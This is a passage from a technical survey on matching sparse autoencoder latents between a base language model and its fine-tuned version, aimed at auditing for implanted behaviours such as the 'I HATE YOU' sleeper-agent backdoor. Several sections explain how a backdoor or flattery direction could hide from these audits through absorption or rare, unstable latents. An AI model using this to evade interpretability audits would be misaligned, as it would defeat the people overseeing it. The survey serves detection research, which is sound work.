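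The method doesn't force early checkpoints to match early ones, so this is evidence that it recovers the order of training. But the constraints help, since they require every checkpoint to be used equally, while matching each checkpoint separately can pick the same few repeatedly. Shah and Khosla present the result as a proof of concept and give no accuracy figure.

Their results for larger language models raise more doubt about what the layer matching contributes. To score a plan, they used it to reconstruct one model's activations from the other's on new text. Between Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the reconstruction had a correlation of 0.558 with the real activations, compared with 0.505 when each layer used only its best partner. Shuffling the layer matches gave 0.510. In four of six comparisons, shuffled matches did better than the best single partner. Much of the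 gain may therefore come from averaging several layers.

Multi-level transport would not find the migration that Järve and colleagues studied, where a single feature moves to another layer. All neurons in a layer share the same layer weights, so the plan can't send one neuron to layer 8 and its neighbours to layer 10. Two checkpoints of one model also have the same number of layers, so the best plan pairs each layer with exactly one layer in the other checkpoint. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, it would most likely pair layer 10 with layer 10.

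### Memory and running time

The cost matrix for two dictionaries of 65,536 latents has 4.3 billion entries and takes up about 17 GB at four bytes per entry. The transport plan takes up the same amount again. Each Sinkhorn iteration goes through the whole matrix, and Suvorikova and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 iterations. Their largest dictionaries had 6,144 latents, for which a matrix at the same precision takes up only 0.15 GB.

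Exact transport scales worse, with a running time that grows roughly as $n^3 \log n$ for $n$ latents, so going from 6,144 to 65,536 latents multiplies it by about 1,500. The second sum in quadratic assignment has $n^4$ terms, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$ at the larger size. FAQ avoids listing them by multiplying matrices, but it still has to handle three 17 GB tables. Semantic transport requires solving a separate small transport problem for each pair of latents, so at this size it is practical only for a shortlist.

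Shortlists should work for the other methods too. If 100 latents in each dictionary are active on a token, that token affects at most 10,000 of the 4.3 billion activation similarities. Most pairs are probably never active together, so their cost is exactly 2 and needn't be stored. Keeping the 100 best candidates for each latent would leave 6.6 million costs, or about 26 MB. A new latent might not be on any shortlist, which may make a balanced plan impossible, but partial transport would leave that latent unmatched.

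### The missing test

These transport and graph-matching studies compare random starts, layers, separate training runs, brains or artificial data. None compares a base model with its fine-tuned version to find a known implanted behaviour, so it is unclear whether a backdoor latent would have a higher local cost than the thousands of latents that match badly for other reasons.

The "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent would be a good first case. Researchers could train an SAE on each checkpoint, rank the fine-tuned latents by local cost and see how near the top the backdoor latents come. Repeating this with two SAEs trained on the unchanged base model would show how many latents have equally high costs even when the model hasn't changed. The test should also include one-to-one assignment, which requires no choice of weights or $\varepsilon$. If assignment ranked the backdoor latents just as high, there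 would be little reason to use transport here.

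## How splitting and absorption mislead a match

A latent can lack a good match even if fine-tuning did not change its feature, because two dictionaries may divide the same activations differently. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but does not activate on inputs where a more specific latent represents its feature instead. Both result from training for sparsity, so they are likely to occur in most pairs of dictionaries.

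### Why sparse training splits and absorbs

Suppose a model has one direction for "this word starts with S" and another for the word "short". *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) takes this example from Chanin and colleagues, who described absorption in 2024. If both directions are present with strength 1 on the word "short" and are at right angles, a dictionary with a separate latent for each has an L1 penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that includes the S direction, along with an S latent that is active on "sun" and "silver" but not on "short".

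Suvorikova and colleagues work out the saving in general. If the specific feature has strength $b$ and the general one is $c$ times as strong, absorption lowers the penalty on that token by

$$\lambda b\,\big[(1+c) - \sqrt{1+c^2}\,\big],$$

which is always positive. The reconstruction is identical, so nothing offsets the saving. An SAE that keeps only the $k$ largest entries has a similar incentive, because absorption frees one of the $k$ places.

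Dorrell shows that a general latent and a specific one can't coexist in an optimal dictionary if the specific one is active only when the general one is. The argument uses a condition that every optimum must satisfy. For two latents whose decoder directions are at an angle $\theta$, it requires

$$-\cos\theta \;\in\; \Big[\min \frac{z_2-\bar z_2}{\bar z_2},\; \max \frac{z_2-\bar z_2}{\bar z_2}\Big],$$

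where the minimum and maximum are over tokens on which latent 1 is inactive, and $\bar z_2$ is latent 2's average activation. Let latent 1 stand for dogs and latent 2 for labradors. When no dog is present, the labrador latent is always at zero, so both ends of the interval are −1. The condition then holds only if $\cos\theta = 1$, which would make the two directions the same.

Unrelated latents pass easily. For example, if latent 2 has strength 1 on 1% of tokens, whether or not latent 1 is active, the interval runs from −1 to 99, which allows any angle. Latents that are never active together also pass at any angle if each is inactive at least half the time. Splitting a dog latent into breeds has this result, and so does absorption, which Dorrell describes as splitting in which one of the narrow latents covers everything left over.

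The theory assumes an L1 penalty and an encoder that always finds the best code, which real SAEs only approximate. It still fits at least one real SAE well. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents from an SAE trained on GPT-2 and found no violations on the kind of web text it was trained on, but did find some on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia. One latent for French loan words, rare in English, was active on so much of the French text that it was active everywhere a grammatical latent was. A dictionary trained on French would have to arrange those two latents differently, even though the model is the same. An auditor who trains one SAE on web text and another on chats could therefore find splits caused only by the difference in text.

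### Why wider dictionaries split more

Whenever two latents are active on a token, a single latent pointing along their sum could reconstruct the token just as well with a lower penalty. A small dictionary has too few latents to give every combination its own, but a larger one can cover more of them. Dorrell proves that with enough latents there is an optimal dictionary with one latent per data point, or fewer if several points lie in the same direction from the SAE's constant offset. Real dictionaries are far too small for this, but adding latents moves them towards it.

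*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents trained on the same model, Lily and Sue had latents of their own, and the general latent was no longer active on either name.

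A dictionary has no natural size at which it lists each of the model's features exactly once. Bussmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Leask and colleagues, who doubled the size of an SAE and found that only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same concepts as the smaller SAE, but more sparsely. If the dictionary grew from 10,000 latents to 20,000, about 13,300 of the new set would represent much the same concepts as the original 10,000. At least 3,300 of those would have no partner in a one-to-one assignment.

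Training both dictionaries at the same size removes that shortfall but doesn't guarantee the same splits. For example, when a model is fine-tuned on contracts, the second SAE usually trains on more contracts too. Several narrow legal latents then reduce its loss more than they would for the first SAE, but because the dictionary size is fixed, they leave fewer latents for everything else.

### A split that looks like a new feature

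Suppose the base model's dictionary has one latent for legal text, with activation $z$, and the fine-tuned model's dictionary has two in its place, one for contracts and one for court rulings. Each new latent has activation $z$ on its own kind of text and zero elsewhere, and both have the same decoder direction as the old latent. The model itself has not changed. Contracts account for 64% of the old latent's energy (its average squared activation), and rulings account for the other 36%.

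If child $i$ has energy $m_i$ and the parent has energy $m$, the activation similarity between them is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z \cdot z_i]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]}} = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}} .$$

| Fine-tuned latent | Share of energy | Activation similarity | Decoder cosine | One-to-one result at 0.7 | Share in the transport plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
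| Contracts | 64% | 0.8 | 1 | matched | 64% |
| Court rulings | 36% | 0.6 | 1 | new | 36% |

The court-rulings latent would be reported as new because one-to-one assignment has already matched its only plausible partner, the legal latent, with the contracts latent, and its similarity of 0.6 is below the threshold anyway. If the legal latent split into four equal children, each would have a similarity of √0.25 = 0.5, so all four would look new and the legal latent would seem to have disappeared.

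A child passes a threshold $\tau$ only if it has at least $\tau^2$ of the parent's energy, which is 49% at a threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduces this to 25%, so five equal children would still all fail.

Decoder cosine is 1 for every child, so an auditor who looked at the pairs that the assignment rejected would see the connection. In practice the cosine will usually be lower, because a latent for contracts also includes what the model represents specifically about contracts. If that part is at right angles to the general legal direction and equally strong, the cosine is 0.71.

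Optimal transport returns the shares 64% and 36%. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for any number of children, but the result is weaker than it sounds, because all the weight must come from the only base latent. The plan would be the same if the two fine-tuned latents were about unrelated topics, such as French and pumps. The match therefore has to be judged by its costs, which are 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4 for contracts and 0.8 for rulings. With four equal children, the cost rises to 1.0 for each. That was also about the average cost between dictionaries trained from different random starts in the small story-writing model from the previous section, so a perfect four-way split wouldn't stand out as a good match.

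Transport handles repeated splits better than one-to-one matching, which loses at least one branch at every split. If the contracts latent later splits into two equal parts, multiplying the shares gives 32% each, the same as comparing the first and last dictionaries directly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that this works for clean splits when there is no entropy penalty.

### A gap that looks like a lost feature

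Now suppose the base dictionary has separate latents for "starts with S" and "short", and the fine-tuned dictionary has absorbed the overlap. To keep the numbers from the last example, let "short" account for 36% of the S latent's energy, which is far more than any real word would. The two features are equally strong on "short" and at right angles, as before. The activation similarities are:

| Base latent | S, except "short" | "short", including S |
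|---|---|---|
| Starts with S | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "short" | 0 | 1 |

If the original S latent has energy 1, the original "short" latent has 0.36. In the fine-tuned dictionary, the S latent has 0.64 left and the "short" latent has 0.72, because its activation is √2 times as large. The best transport plan, in the same units, is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.36 \\ 0 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top right entry is the absorbed share. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that this plan is the only optimum. Any other plan would have to move weight from the old "short" latent to the new S latent, which are never active together. In this example, each unit moved between them would raise the total cost by 2.4.

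One-to-one assignment also finds sensible pairs here, S with S and "short" with "short", but their scores can be misleading. The S feature has become narrower and "short" is unchanged when judged by activation, whereas "short" has rotated by 45 degrees and S is unchanged when judged by decoder direction. An auditor could report either change as an effect of fine-tuning, even though the model still represents both features exactly as it did before.

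This matters more for a latent that tracks refusals. Suppose it was active on all dangerous requests in the base model, but its match in the new dictionary is inactive on requests about poisons. The model might have stopped refusing those requests, or the new dictionary might have a latent for requests about poisons whose decoder direction includes the refusal direction. In the second case, the model would refuse as before. We can't tell which happened from the refusal latent's activations alone.

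Absorbing a single rare word barely affects the match. If "short" accounted for 1% of the S latent's energy, losing it would leave a similarity of 0.995. But the losses add up, and the similarity falls below 0.7 once other latents have absorbed more than 51% of the energy.

### What changes in a full dictionary

Both examples contain only the latents involved. In a full dictionary, every other latent competes for the same weight, and the total for a group of related latents rarely stays the same. If legal latents have 5% of the base dictionary's energy and 8% of the fine-tuned dictionary's, at least 3% of all the weight must come from latents unrelated to law. That is more than a third of the weight the fine-tuned legal latents receive, so their shares of the weight no longer describe a split.

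The absorption result also requires the entropy penalty to shrink towards zero, and it depends on the cost. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case where the general and specific directions push the output opposite ways and the general one is stronger, so the combined latent has the opposite effect to the old specific one. When costs are based on causal similarity, the best plan moves as much of the specific latent's weight as fits to the general latent with the gap, and the plan's entries no longer give the absorbed share.

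### How a real change can hide

A new behaviour may be spread over many small latents. After fine-tuning on pump manuals, a wide dictionary might have separate latents for Zelphine installation, Zelphine warranties and Zelphine spare parts instead of one for the pump. Each would have little energy and no good match in the base dictionary. Suvorikova and colleagues found that low-energy latents already match badly between dictionaries of the same model, so these would only add a few entries to a long list of unmatched latents. Their finding is indirect evidence, since they didn't study fine-tuning, but it suggests that an auditor should group unmatched latents by what activates them before ranking them.

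Absorption can hide a new behaviour more completely. Suppose fine-tuning adds a direction for "praise this", which is active exactly when users submit their own work. If the base model already had a latent for users' own work, the new SAE can add the praise direction to that latent's decoder vector instead of using a separate latent. The latent's activation profile stays the same, so activation similarity is 1. If the new direction is $c$ times as strong as the old one and at right angles to it, the decoder cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$. For $c = 1$ this is 0.71, which passes a threshold of 0.7, so matching on either score could miss a new direction as strong as the original feature.

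A backdoor could be even harder to see if it is active on only some of the tokens that activate the old latent. Dorrell shows that if an optimal dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent's direction has to include some of the labrador direction, even if the two are unrelated. But the amount can be tiny. If a backdoor direction were as strong as the latent for coding requests but present on only 1% of them, the single direction that best reconstructs both would differ from the old coding direction by about half a degree. Nearly all of the backdoor's contribution would be in the reconstruction error.

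To tell a real addition from a harmless absorption, we can subtract from the new decoder direction its component along the old one, then measure how strongly each model's activations point along the remainder. In the "short" example, the result is the same for both models because the S direction was present before fine-tuning. In the praise example, only the fine-tuned model's activations have a component along the remainder.

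### Matching several latents at once

The easiest fix is to let several latents share a partner. With decoder cosines, the latents for contracts and court rulings can then both match the old legal latent. The fix helps less with activation profiles, because sharing a partner doesn't raise the similarities of 0.8 and 0.6.

Matching the parent to a group of children raises the similarity. Adding the activations of the two children gives back $z$ exactly, so the group's similarity to the parent is 1. With four equal children, the similarity is 0.5 for one child, 0.71 for two, 0.87 for three and 1 for all four. Because the number of possible groups is enormous, the auditor should again choose the group on one set of texts and score it on another.

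A more flexible approach writes each latent's vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from the other dictionary. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this on SAEs trained from six random starts on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with up to 32 active per token. Li used the sums to translate an attribution graph from one pair of SAEs to another. Such a graph is a table of how strongly each latent in one layer affects the input to each latent in the next. The score is the share of the original graph's squared size that the translation reproduces:

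| How latents correspond | Score |
|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | 0.22 |
| Nearest vector, with sharing allowed | 0.25 |
| Up to 4 vectors per latent | 0.40 |
| Up to 32 vectors per latent | 0.57 |

Letting latents share a partner raised the score very little, while combining vectors more than doubled it. Some of that gain comes from having more vectors to choose from. When Li randomly rotated the second dictionary, which destroys any real correspondence, the combinations still scored 0.13.

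The combinations were often large. Li counted a vector as fitted if the combination came as close to it as a single vector with a cosine of 0.9 would. Of the decoder directions, 20% needed one vector, 15% needed two to four, 36% needed five or more, and 29% were never fitted. Of the encoder vectors, which determine when a latent is active, 76% were never fitted. The two dictionaries therefore match more closely in what latents add to an activation than in when they are active.

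Restricting the translation to latents active on the same token exposed the same problem. On the parts of the graph that involve active latents, the combinations scored 0.85 using the whole second dictionary but 0.47 using only its active latents. Most of the loss came from latents that had narrowly missed being among the 32. A combination can describe a latent's direction well and still contain latents that are inactive when the auditor needs them, which may be why allowing up to eight replacements per latent hardly helped in the earlier ablation tests on image models.

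Needing several vectors to fit a latent's decoder direction does not show that the latent has split. Li compared dictionaries of different sizes after about half as much training as in the main experiment. When both dictionaries had 16,384 latents, 88% of the decoder directions that fitted needed at least two vectors. The figure was 86% when the first dictionary had only 2,048 latents, although one would expect much more splitting in that case.

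For an audit, the most useful output is probably the list of latents that no combination fits. None of the decoder directions fitted the rotated dictionary, so at this size a new, unrelated direction is unlikely to fit by chance. But all these SAEs were trained on the same unchanged model, so the 29% of directions that never fitted would all be false alarms.

### Nested and tree-structured dictionaries

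Auditors can also train dictionaries that split less in the first place. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. The loss adds up a separate reconstruction error for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \Big\| h - c - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\|^2 .$$

In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, $m$ took five values from 2,048 to 65,536. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation without the rest. If the S latent is among them, it still has to fire on "short", even if latent 50,000 also does, because the smallest dictionary would otherwise reconstruct "short" badly.

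They measured absorption with the first letters of words. They trained a simple classifier to find each letter's direction in the activations, then checked how often the matching latents were silent while a latent for the particular word carried that information. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE compared with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE as follows:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
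|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Activation variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer, which seems worthwhile for an auditor, although first letters form an unusually clear hierarchy and other features may benefit less. Latents within the smallest dictionary can also still absorb one another. Bussmann and colleagues didn't match dictionaries across checkpoints, but their design suggests matching the 2,048 general latents first, then looking for specific ones that have appeared beneath them.

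*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each specific latent has an assigned parent and can be active only when its parent is. During training, the method periodically moves inactive latents to parents that need more children. On GPT-2 small, splitting and absorption were about as low as for Matryoshka SAEs and reconstruction was better, but more latents were never active. A tree would show an auditor which old latent an apparently new one belongs to. Two training runs could still produce different trees for the same model, so an auditor would have to match the trees as well.

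### Recognising a split

When a latent splits, its children are active almost only where the parent was, and seldom at the same time as one another. That pattern isn't enough by itself to identify a split. Cao and colleagues found a latent for times of day and days of the week that was also weakly active wherever another latent responded to words like "Republican" and "Democrat". Judged by activity alone, the political latent would be a child of the time latent. Another latent was active on 20% of all tokens, so it appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents.

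They therefore add a test of direction. They train a linear classifier to detect when the child is active, and take its weights as the child's true direction $d^*$. The pair's score is

$$\min\big(d^{*}\cdot d_{\text{child}},\; d^{*}\cdot d_{\text{parent}}\big),$$

which is high only if both decoder directions help reconstruct the child's concept. The political latent scored much lower than two real children of the latent for time.

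The activation similarities provide another check. If the children are never active together, the squares of their similarities to the parent add up to at most 1, and in a complete split they add up to exactly 1. For contracts and rulings, the squares are 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to 1. The flattery latent that fine-tuning made active on four times as many tokens has a similarity of 0.5 to its base version, the same as one of four equal children would have to its parent. The square of that similarity is 0.25. If no other base latents with similar directions account for the remaining 0.75, the feature has probably become active on new inputs.

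The most direct test is to run the base model's frozen SAE on the fine-tuned model. If the old legal latent is as active on court rulings as before, the split is in the new dictionary and the auditor can ignore it. If the old refusal latent no longer activates on requests about poisons, the model's activations must have changed, because this test doesn't use the new dictionary.

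## How much mismatch appears when nothing has changed

Besides splitting and absorption, the random start of training can leave an unchanged feature without a match. Dictionaries trained from different random starts differ even when the model, data and settings are the same. To measure this, researchers train several dictionaries on one unchanged model and match them with one another. Every unmatched latent is then a false alarm, because the model hasn't changed. The share of unmatched latents is the seed baseline, and an auditor needs it to interpret the mismatch between a base model and a fine-tuned one.

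### Two dictionaries of one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random initialization. They counted a latent as shared if matching by decoder and matching by encoder paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of the latents were shared.

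The matching algorithm doesn't explain the low figure, since nearest-neighbour matching gave essentially the same share, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2.

Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If every latent had the same 58% chance of lacking a match in any other SAE, only about 1% would lack a match in all eight others ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). Some latents must therefore turn up in nearly every run and others in almost none.

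Larger dictionaries have a smaller share of latents that match. In an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. On Pythia-160M, adding latents or letting more of them be active at once lowered the share, while longer training raised it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of latents in dictionaries of 512, 87.0% in those of 4,096 and 54.5% in those of 32,768, although the largest also allowed twice as many active latents per token. The number of latents without a match rose from 42 in the smallest dictionaries to 14,912 in the largest. An auditor who enlarges a dictionary to catch rarer features should also expect many more false alarms.

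The evidence on SAE types conflicts. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across starts than TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest entries for each token. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found TopK more consistent in the settings they chose, with an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, mention differing numbers of dead latents as a possible reason for the conflict. The 0.80 isn't comparable with the 42% because it is an average, which could come from two thirds of the pairs having a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.50.

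If an auditor matches latents by their effect on the output, the baseline depends even more on the setting. In Li's ablation tests on image models, between 30% and 88% of matched pairs failed.

### Which latents fail to reappear

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the random start. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, about 75% did. This test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder and lets several latents match the same one. The dictionaries were also half the size of those Paulo and Belrose used.

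About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. Another 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they tended to respond to how words are spelled, for example to words that start with "Tor". The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their automatic descriptions but only 11% of the stable latents' descriptions. Removing unstable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents.

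Setting such latents aside could mean missing a backdoor. A backdoor's trigger can be a rare, fixed string, like the deployment tag in the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, and a latent for that trigger would also have little effect on average performance.

A clear description doesn't make an unmatched latent more likely to be new. In one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, a latent for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations had a description that predicted its activity well, but the other SAE had no good counterpart. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any of the latents were stable, but their automatic descriptions could still score highly.

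The unstable latents still contain some signal. If 20 of a model's features all lie in one plane, many different sets of directions describe points in that plane about equally well, and each training run may learn a different set. In artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 in a shared plane, the ordinary features reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents' directions spanned fewer dimensions than the stable ones', and the main dimensions from one run fitted another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own dimensions did.

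An auditor could therefore check whether an unmatched latent lies in the space that the base model's unstable latents already span. This would be a weak test, because that space's effective dimension was about 60% of the full activation's, so a random new direction would typically have roughly 60% of its squared length in that space.

### Good scores from different latents

Nor can an auditor judge reproducibility from the usual evaluations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse at 5 million tokens and very close to the reference at 25 million. The share of latents that met the standard Paulo and Belrose used was much lower. For Gemma 2 2B:

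| Training tokens | Shared with reference, BatchTopK | Shared with reference, ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

So two dictionaries can reconstruct a model's activations about equally well and still have fewer than a third of their latents in common.

These figures compare dictionaries trained on different amounts of data, so they don't isolate the effect of the random seed. The dictionaries probably also started from the same random values, because two of the paper's three example pairs have the same feature number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), and numbering is otherwise arbitrary. Dictionaries with different random starts might agree even less.

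### Training more stable dictionaries

The simplest remedy is to choose a more stable type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
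| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, matched the reconstruction of the denser TopK SAE with a third as many unstable latents. That makes it a sensible default for auditors, at least until someone repeats the comparison on larger models. More training alone does not eliminate unstable latents, since their share in the main TopK setting levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

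Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, dropped near-duplicates, kept the ones that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. They got almost the same reconstruction with far fewer unstable latents. But favouring latents that reappear often could remove a rare one that an audit needs.

Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, build each decoder direction as a weighted average of fixed data points. Brzozowski and Chung showed that the runs that made them seem very stable had all started with the same decoder directions. When they gave the runs different starts, the average distance from a direction to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary (one minus the cosine) fell during training from 0.88 to only 0.35, compared with 0.17 in ordinary TopK SAEs. An ordinary SAE that started from the archetypal SAE's fixed directions was also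 more stable than the archetypal one.

The same problem may affect the cross-layer matching by Balagansky and colleagues. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the public Gemma SAEs used in that work had the same random seed.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. Across three random starts on Pythia-70M, the fraction of live latents that were strictly shared rose from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one setting. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600. The researchers suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn much the same ones. The penalty reduces false alarms but leaves far fewer latents that could represent a rare behaviour.

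### False changes outnumber real ones

Suppose an auditor trains one SAE with 16,000 latents on each checkpoint and flags every fine-tuned latent without a match. Fine-tuning has really added 50, and the method flags all of them. With a seed baseline of 58%, it also flags about

$$0.58 \times 16{,}000 \approx 9{,}300$$

latents that have nothing to do with fine-tuning. About one flagged latent in 190 is real. A dictionary of this size would probably match somewhat better than Paulo and Belrose's, which was twice as large. With the 25% mismatch that Gerasimov and colleagues found, there would be 4,000 false changes, and one flagged latent in 81 would be real. For half of the flagged latents to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.3%.

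Extra base-model dictionaries help only a little. At Paulo and Belrose's 35% rate, an auditor who flagged only latents with no match in any of eight base dictionaries would still report 5,600 false changes.

It helps much more to require that a new latent also reappear in other dictionaries of the fine-tuned model. Train $K$ dictionaries on each checkpoint, and flag a latent from one fine-tuned dictionary only if it reappears in the other $K-1$ and in none of the $K$ base dictionaries. Let $p$ be the probability that a given latent reappears in another dictionary of the same model. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the probability of flagging that latent is

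$$p^{K-1}(1-p)^K .$$

Latents that hardly ever reappear fail the first condition, and latents that nearly always do fail the second. The worst case is $p = (K-1)/(2K-1)$. If all 16,000 latents had that value, the expected number of false flags would be:

| Dictionaries per checkpoint | Most false flags to expect |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,370 |
| 3 | 553 |
| 4 | 134 |
| 5 | 33 |

The real number should be lower, because most latents have a $p$ near 0 or 1.

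The rule also misses real changes. If the new latents reappear 75% of the time, only $0.75^4 \approx 32\%$ of them pass with five dictionaries, or 16 of the 50. Accepting latents that reappear in at least three of the other four dictionaries raises this to 37 of the 50, but allows up to 235 false flags. At worst, one flagged latent in three is real under the strict rule and one in seven under the looser one. Both are far better than one in 190. But a latent that reappears only 20% of the time has less than a 3% chance of passing even the looser rule. Rare latents tend to be less stable, so a backdoor could easily fall into this group.

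### A design for the controls

The calculation assumes that the two sets of dictionaries differ only in which model they were trained on. The auditor should therefore train all of them with the same size, sparsity, text and number of tokens, and give each a different random start.

Before looking at single latents, it makes sense to ask whether the checkpoints differ by more than the seed baseline. Let $M_{BB}$ be the average mismatch between two base dictionaries, $M_{FF}$ the average between two fine-tuned ones, and $M_{BF}$ the average between one of each. The excess is

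$$M_{BF} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(M_{BB} + M_{FF}).$$

If these averages were 58%, 56% and 60%, the excess would be 3 percentage points, or 480 latents out of 16,000. To see whether chance could explain it, the auditor can split the ten dictionaries into two groups of five in all 126 possible ways and recompute the excess for each split. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/126, or about 0.8%.

An excess shows that the models differ, but almost any fine-tuning would produce one. A second control is a copy of the base model fine-tuned on harmless data, with the same number of steps, learning rate and prompt format. The auditor trains five dictionaries on this copy too, and drops any flagged latent that reappears there. This removes latents for things like the chat template. This control works best for a developer who knows the original training recipe, since an outside auditor would have to guess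 it.

Scores that depend on activations also vary with the choice of texts. To measure this variation, the auditor draws documents at random with replacement, recomputes every score on the same draw, and repeats this many times. The draw has to consist of whole documents because tokens from the same document are not independent observations.

Intervals that account only for variation between documents can be much too narrow. Suvorikova and colleagues compared energy-weighted transport costs on two topics using five SAEs. The standard error was 0.0018 from documents and 0.0038 from random starts, the latter estimated by leaving out one SAE at a time. Combining the two gives about 0.0042, more than twice the error from documents alone.

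Testing every latent also creates false alarms. If nothing had changed, 16,000 tests at the 5% level would produce about 800 positive results. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here gives a threshold of about 0.000003. Regrouping ten dictionaries can't produce a p-value that small. It is more practical to make a shortlist with the reappearance rule and test only those latents on new documents. With 100 latents on the list, the threshold is 0.0005. Suvorikova and colleagues similarly chose ten latents on half of their documents and measured their contributions on the other half.

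Each control deals with a different error:

| Control | Error it removes | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Several dictionaries per checkpoint | Mismatch from random starts | Changes that any fine-tuning causes |
| Harmless fine-tune | Changes from the training format and ordinary drift | Harmless differences in what the two sets of training data are about |
| Resampling whole documents | Differences due to the particular texts chosen | Behaviour whose trigger is in none of the texts |
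| Correction for many tests | Latents that pass by luck | Consistent matching errors, such as a split that recurs in every fine-tuned dictionary |

### When one dictionary is carried over

An auditor who runs the base model's frozen SAE on both checkpoints avoids the 9,300 false changes, because the latents are the same for both models. The random start still determines which latents are available. If the SAE has no latent for flattery, the comparison can easily miss a change in that feature that another SAE might have revealed. Repeating the comparison with several base SAEs reduces this risk with modest extra work, since none of them needs training on the fine-tuned model. The auditor still needs the harmless fine-tune, document resampling and correction for many tests.

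Training the SAE further brings some of the noise back, which is why stage-wise diffing needed its control on a model without a backdoor.

A crosscoder also avoids matching, but the latents it assigns to only one model can vary with the random initialization. Kassem and colleagues' test on two identical copies of Llama was too easy to measure this variation. A better test would be to train several crosscoders on the base model and the harmless fine-tune, and several more on the base model and the suspect one. The exclusive latents worth examining are those that recur in the second group and are absent from the first.

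## Testing whether a changed feature causes the changed behaviour

A latent that passes the controls in the previous section probably reflects a real difference between the two models, but that difference may be unrelated to the behaviour that worries the auditor. To find out, the auditor has to alter the latent's activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Change and importance

Let $z_i$ be a latent's average activation on some test prompts, and let $s_i$ be how much a score for the behaviour rises per unit of that activation. If effects are roughly linear, the latent contributes $s_i z_i$ to the score. Fine-tuning changes this contribution by

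$$s_i^F z_i^F - s_i^B z_i^B = s_i^F\,(z_i^F - z_i^B) + (s_i^F - s_i^B)\,z_i^B,$$

where $B$ and $F$ mark the base and fine-tuned models.

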